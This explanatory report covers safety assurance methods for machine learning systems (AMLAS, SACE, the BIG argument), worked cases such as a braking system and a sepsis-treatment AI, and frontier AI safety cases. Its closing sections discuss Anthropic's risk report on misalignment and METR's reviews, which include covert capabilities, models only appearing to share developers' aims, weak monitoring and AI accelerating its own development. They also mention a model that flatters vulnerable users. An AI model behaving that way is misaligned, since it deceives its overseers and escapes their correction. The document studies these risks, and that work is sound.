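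In the simulator, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres a second before hitting them. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that the car begin to brake. The team recorded zero delay every time, but measured it from when the radar first reported danger, so the test would not detect a late radar report. A safety case for the ML component alone would not detect one either.

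In simulation, SMIRK never braked for a non-pedestrian object, but the only such objects were basic shapes such as cones and spheres. The simulator contains only what someone has put there, and Borg and colleagues say that this particularly limits how far anyone can trust the negative examples.

They found that AMLAS worked well alongside ISO 21448, which kept attention on the whole braking system while AMLAS organised the evidence about machine learning. They could also apply both after building a prototype, which is useful to companies that rarely start from scratch. The main difficulty was the size of the safety case, which was large even for this very restricted system. The team also took a long time to agree on what its measurements meant. For example, a correctly spotted pedestrian counts as a false positive if the box around them fits badly, which newcomers found baffling. To choose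 between models, the team replaced YOLO's default formula with a simpler score that was easier to interpret.

Because the industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. The missing record is also awkward for a method that relies on reviewers being able to trace each piece of evidence to its source.

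Neither of these examples covers real use, where new hazards can appear. Paterson and colleagues report one such hazard in an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis, now in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, staff encountered cases in which the tool correctly classified the tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on the tissue map. The original analysis had not listed this as a hazard, so the team had to revisit the analysis. A monitor that checked only the classifications would have recorded these cases as successes.

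### Generating the argument from the design

Some of the faults in these two cases are clerical. One of SMIRK's limits is 1% in one place and 3% in another, and the wildfire case lists urban land as in scope after the tests had ruled it out. Software could catch errors like these if the argument were linked to its supporting documents.

Hawkins had worked on such links well before AMLAS. In a 2015 paper, *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues complain that many real assurance cases are "cartoon arguments", which copy a common pattern and include too little about the actual system. Their remedy starts with an argument pattern containing blanks, each labelled with a type such as "trusted software component". A second file, the weaving model, records which kind of item in the design fills each blank. A program then reads the design, finds every matching item and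 writes a claim for each.

Their example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter an untrusted network. One of its two trusted components encrypts the content, and the other lets through only the address information the network needs to deliver the message. From a single line of the pattern, the program produces a claim for each trusted component in the design, stating that the component enforces its own security rule. Where information is missing, the program leaves a visible blank for an engineer to investigate.

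Most arguments draw on several models. A claim about a component's failure may need the component's name from the architecture and the effect of the failure from a separate analysis. In *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly therefore require engineers to record the dependencies between models explicitly, completely and correctly. Doing this by hand is a lot of work, and an error in the recorded dependencies would spread through the argument.

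The tools also need a common format. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a specification from the industry body Object Management Group, defines the parts of an assurance case and how they relate, so different programs can handle the same argument. The 2015 paper extended it to cover GSN patterns. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), which Hawkins co-wrote with Wei, Kelly and Dai, argues that the metamodel offers richer features than existing languages for assurance cases. The paper also describes building the cases as still manual, lengthy and informal.

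AMLAS has a simpler tool of its own. According to the University of York's *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (2022), the free program guides users through the activities, creates the safety case automatically and shows how much work remains. The university's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) describes the program as an add-in for the diagram software Microsoft Visio that carries each document forward to the later stages that need it.

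This is consistent with Hawkins's argument in 2025 that safety cases need a better process more than they need new tools. The 2015 paper already treated writing a pattern as creative work that would remain largely manual, and automated only filling it in. A linked tool could have flagged the 1% and the 3%, but not the 52 false alerts a month, because that number is the same in every document. A person has to ask whether a national figure makes sense for one state. A display of how much is left to do could even make people less likely to ask, if a team starts to treat completing the documents as the goal.

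### Guidance, standards and certificates

When York published AMLAS in February 2021, Hawkins said that many new ML components would go into safety-critical products, but that the team had not found "a clear and detailed assurance process" to accompany their development (University of York, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components*, 2021). He was blunter in March 2022, calling current practice "haphazard, with very little guidance or set standards in place" (University of York, *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI*, 2022). He added that if companies put the rush to market first, an unsafe product would sooner or later cause a serious accident.

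The warning gives no date and is hard to test. Paterson and colleagues note that machine learning failures have already contributed to accidents and deaths. The complaint about missing standards is more specific, and it raises the question of what AMLAS is, because the same announcement calls AMLAS the "first standardised procedure" of its kind.

AMLAS is guidance, which developers may follow, adapt or ignore. A standard comes from a recognised standards body through a formal process of agreement, and a regulator or customer can require it. A certificate is an authorised body's decision that a particular product has met particular requirements. Following AMLAS could produce evidence for that decision but does not amount to certification, partly because AMLAS has no pass mark. Hawkins and colleagues explain in the wildfire paper that domain experts or regulations must set the acceptable level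 of risk. Two developers could therefore complete all six stages and produce systems with very different levels of safety.

A deeper obstacle to certifying an ML component by itself is that, according to Paterson, Hawkins and their co-authors, a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, the component's role within it, and a particular environment and set of hazards. The wildfire network, for example, did well over forest and farmland but failed in Tokyo. In 2022 Hawkins likewise described the argument about a model as something "to feed into your system safety case". A certificate for the component would have to name the model version, the hardware and the conditions of use, and someone would have to review it whenever any of these changed. That is inconvenient for a company selling one detector to many manufacturers. The company could still supply a safety case that states its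 assumptions, but each buyer would have to check them against its own product.

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has "supported policy and industry guidance" in three fields. They point to supplementary guidance from the English National Health Service on using AMLAS in healthcare, an introductory booklet on assuring AI from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. The first two are guidance, and ISO/PAS 8800, though it comes from a standards body, is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. The claim of support is York's own, and "supported" could mean anything from a citation to a shared method.

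The health service's involvement is the best documented. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined how AMLAS would apply to healthcare. They came from York, two companies and NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's technology. They saw a need for this work because regulators were approving more machine learning products under rules written for conventional software. Ibrahim Habli, a co-author of both AMLAS and the review, said in York's 2022 announcement that no published standard yet dealt with the specific problems of assuring the safety of digital health technology.

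Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the question of monitoring, they don't yet know how to define precise metrics for safety requirements in AMLAS or how to justify the demands on data from a safety perspective. The lack of precise metrics is a practical problem in both worked cases, which depend heavily on a score of 0.99 or a target borrowed from an example.

They also limit the scope, and large language models are outside their main concern. Because AMLAS focuses on labelled examples, it needs an extension for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Another team had nevertheless already applied AMLAS to such a system, which recommends sepsis treatment. The data stage would probably need the most rework, because reinforcement learning has no set of correct labels to check.

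## From component to whole system: SACE, the BIG argument and an AI for treating sepsis

A safety case for an ML component rests on the assumptions that the component has the right requirements and that the rest of the system will use its output sensibly. AMLAS starts from those requirements and does not examine the system's other decisions. For example, an automatic insulin pump could measure a patient's rising blood sugar correctly but keep delivering insulin at the same rate. The component that measures blood sugar would have met its requirements, but the patient would still be in danger.

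*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) first set out York's method for the whole system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated it in July under the same title, mainly by changing the stage on verification. SACE applies to systems that can take decisions without direct human control. Its eight stages run alongside a company's ordinary safety process and add what autonomy requires. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is supported by the claims that the system is safe within the setting its designers defined and that it remains safe if it leaves that setting.

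### From the setting to the hazards

Engineers first write down what the system will do by itself, where it will do it and what situations it will meet there. The description of where it will operate is called the operational domain model, and it is hard to know how detailed to make it. For a robot that delivers packages in an office, "doors" is too vague, because laser sensors may not detect a translucent one. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But each distinction multiplies the number of combinations, as it did for the stop-sign images, until nobody can analyse them all. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list of scenarios for an urban street can be complete. Engineers will not have designed a mitigation for any hazardous scenario they miss.

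The second stage examines the system's decisions. For each one, the engineers list what is really there, what the system has detected and what it could do next. The guidance works through a robot that has an object in its path:

| Robot's choice | Object detected | Object not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision |
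| Change path to avoid the object | Safe | Not possible |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction |

The columns differ in only one row, because the outcome depends on the real object and the robot's choice. The robot's detection only helps to explain that choice. The guidance therefore defines a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. In one example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters. The car may have failed to detect the cyclist, or detected the cyclist and misjudged the gap. A safety case for the detector alone would cover only the first cause.

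A system can also react to something that isn't there, as when a car stops for an imaginary cyclist. If we count both kinds of error, the robot's four choices give 16 combinations for one decision about one object. This count leaves out whether the object is a child or the floor is wet, both of which can make a collision worse.

### A safe way to operate

The third stage produces a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the whole system must behave to control these hazards. Its requirements describe behaviour that an outsider could observe. A self-driving car, for example, must keep far enough from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The distance depends on assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and the friction of the road, and the safety case must state and justify those assumptions.

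The concept also covers what the system should do when part of it fails. A shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors can take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. The insulin pump example is less convincing. If the pump loses its connection to the hospital's patient records, the designers may prevent it from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. But keeping the rate constant while blood sugar rises is one of the guidance's own hazardous scenarios. The fallback is safe only if someone arrives in time, and another example requirement is that the pump's alarms must not disturb intensive-care nurses unnecessarily. SACE requires engineers to check every fallback against the list of hazards, and in this case the check should lead them to revise the design.

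Next, the engineers pass the requirements down through the design, one tier at a time. In one example, a self-driving car is divided into sensing, control and actuation. Control is then divided into perception, decision and planning, and perception into localisation, detection and prediction. At each tier the engineers must explain why meeting the lower requirements would satisfy the higher ones. When a requirement reaches a component that uses machine learning, they can switch to AMLAS, so a figure such as the stop-sign detector's 80 metres should come from this process. That detector's score of 0.90 did not guarantee the 95% it was meant to represent, and a whole car has many more steps at which the original intent can get lost.

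The remaining stages cover the design, the failures it might introduce, operation outside the intended setting, and verification. A system may leave that setting as planned, with a person taking over, or by accident. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024), which Hawkins co-wrote, points out that handing control back to a person can be impracticable or unethical. Engineers must therefore show that the system detects the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions and minimises risk while outside it. The boundary is hardest to detect when conditions change gradually, as when fog thickens.

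SACE covers work done before deployment. It takes the meaning of "sufficiently safe" as given, which is a large omission. The UK Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be, offering three comparisons with human drivers, and none won majority support. Someone has to settle this question before SACE can establish that a system is safe enough.

### The BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) bring that question into the safety case. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy and equity, and acknowledges trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments so that a reader can trace one to another and see who is accountable. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes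 paying attention to the setting and matching the effort to the risk.

The University of York's *The BIG Argument* combines SACE and AMLAS with PRAISE, York's method for ethics assurance. The ethics argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risks and whether that is acceptable. This determines what "sufficiently safe" means in the system argument, which identifies the hazards and derives requirements for each part of the system. A model argument then shows that the AI model meets the requirements that apply to it. AMLAS provides this argument for a model built for one purpose, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, needs a different one.

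The ethics argument can expose problems that a single safety target would miss. In SMIRK, for example, the safety cage made the system miss additional people, most of them men. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, because checking whether a medical system works equally well for different groups may require sensitive patient data. Under BIG, developers are expected to set out such conflicts, but the people responsible still have to decide how to resolve them.

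### Tracing a hazard into training

One of the paper's examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors raise blood pressure with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The AI recommends a dose, and a clinician decides whether to follow it.

For a system like this, the ethics argument must address whether the likely benefit to patients justifies the new risks, whether the advice is equally good for different groups, and whether clinicians are really free to reject it. The system argument covers the patient, the clinician and the software together. One hazard it includes is a sudden large change in vasopressor dose, which could make blood pressure rise or fall sharply. A clinician might notice bad advice and ignore it, but the safety case would need evidence that clinicians do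 so reliably when they are busy.

The model argument then has to show how often the AI recommends such changes. In a comparison on 2,160 cases, these changes made up 3% of clinicians' decisions and 35% of the original model's recommendations. After the developers changed the model's training objective and inputs, the model's figure fell to 8%.

Both changes could matter. A model trained on rewards learns to avoid sudden changes in dose only if they affect the reward. And if its inputs contain no information about the current dose, it cannot detect that its advice would change the dose suddenly. A general score for the quality of the recommendations might not have revealed either problem. The developers found a measurable fault because the safety analysis started from what could hurt a patient, and they could correct it because they traced the hazard back to the training.

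The comparison counted changes in dose rather than deaths or recoveries, so it does not show that patients would do better. Some large changes are presumably right, since clinicians make them too, and the percentages don't show whether the model's 8% include the cases that needed one. A model that never changed the dose would get the best possible score, 0%, but could be lethal for the same reason as the insulin pump that keeps its rate constant. The new rate is still more than twice the clinicians'. Before relying on the model, a hospital would need to know what happens in those remaining cases and whether the new objective made other recommendations worse.

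### Models without a fixed purpose

Unlike the sepsis team, the developer of a large language model may not know who will use it or for what. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that companies are already putting such models into clinical assistants and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They say these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific setting.

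For general-purpose models, the BIG paper offers an argument pattern with two branches. The developer first names an unacceptable outcome, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. In the first branch, the developer argues that the model cannot cause that outcome by working out which abilities the outcome would require, testing for them and showing that the model lacks at least one. In the second, the developer accepts that the model might contribute to the outcome and argues that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Evidence for this could include training the model to refuse, restricting who can use it and monitoring what they do.

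The first branch suits a developer who cannot predict how people will use the model, because if the model lacks an essential ability, it lacks it wherever it is used. But this works only for outcomes that are hard to bring about. Any model that can write a sentence can state the wrong dose of a drug, so a hospital has to use the second branch, where the risk depends on who reads the sentence and whether anyone checks it.

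Habli and colleagues admit that argument patterns for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are still immature and need case studies. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's announcement, Habli called BIG "an actionable position paper", which is a fair description. The experiment in the sepsis example tests the part of the structure that deals with purpose-specific models, not the new pattern.

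### Can the case come before the setting?

Other researchers had already proposed safety cases for frontier models, starting from the models' capabilities. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe sixteen arguments that a developer could use, and rate each on its practicality, the most confidence it could give and how well it would work on very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three. Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers have since drafted a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks.

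There are practical reasons to start with capabilities. The developer decides whether to release a model before most of its uses exist, and for some models release may be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. Requiring a full description of every use would mean either never releasing the model or releasing it without a safety case. A hospital that later builds a product on the model also can't easily test whether the model could help make a weapon, so someone has to test for that earlier.

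In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that frontier safety cases have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Hawkins is not an author, but Habli led the BIG paper, so the critique comes from people with a stake in the alternative. They mainly complain that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. The claim that a model is safe rests on tests having found no serious problem, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want evidence about the choice of training data and methods, and about what happens from release until the model is withdrawn.

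They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. The cyberattack template uses evidence to directly support a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. SACE's argument patterns use assurance claim points to mark where a case needs such an argument. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves out lesser harms, such as those from a model that flatters vulnerable users. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that threshold.

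The complaint about development is sound, but the comparison with aircraft makes the alternative look better than it is. Engineers can often calculate how much load a wing will bear from its design, but nobody can use a training method to calculate how a language model will behave. Evidence about training can show where to look for problems and may justify more or less confidence, but much of the evidence still has to come from testing.

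The two sides are closer on context than they first appear. Clymer and colleagues, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, define a safety case in terms of deployment "to a particular setting". The critics' own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which names no particular use. It then covers the danger that the model helps to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This improves on a single test before release, but the model's setting is still largely unknown.

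Established methods also don't settle how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a tiny chance of one would dominate the assessment. They suggest using the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is too high for any reduction in its probability, so someone would first have to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum acceptable probability.

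The model's developer and whoever puts it into a particular product would each need to make a safety argument. The developer could sensibly argue about severe outcomes that depend mainly on the model's abilities, and state the conditions under which that argument holds. Whoever puts the model into the product would then make the case for that product, including the ordinary errors that the developer's argument leaves out.

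### A current test: Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an argument of this general kind in August 2026. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. Two of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence for the second claim includes the training processes as well as tests of the finished models, so the report at least partly answers the complaint that frontier safety cases ignore development. It also covers in detail one known setting, Anthropic's internal use of the models.

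METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

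In terms of the BIG pattern, the argument rested mostly on the first branch. One reason not to rely on the second is that, in its report, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model did have unknown and pervasive misalignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their findings show that a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it, which is easier when the claims are set out separately. They assessed only one company's argument, so the findings don't show whether a case built on York's methods would have been more convincing.

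An argument from limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI would speed up its own development. METR had much more access than before, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A developer who relies on the first branch therefore has to make the argument again for each more capable model, using tests that become less informative.
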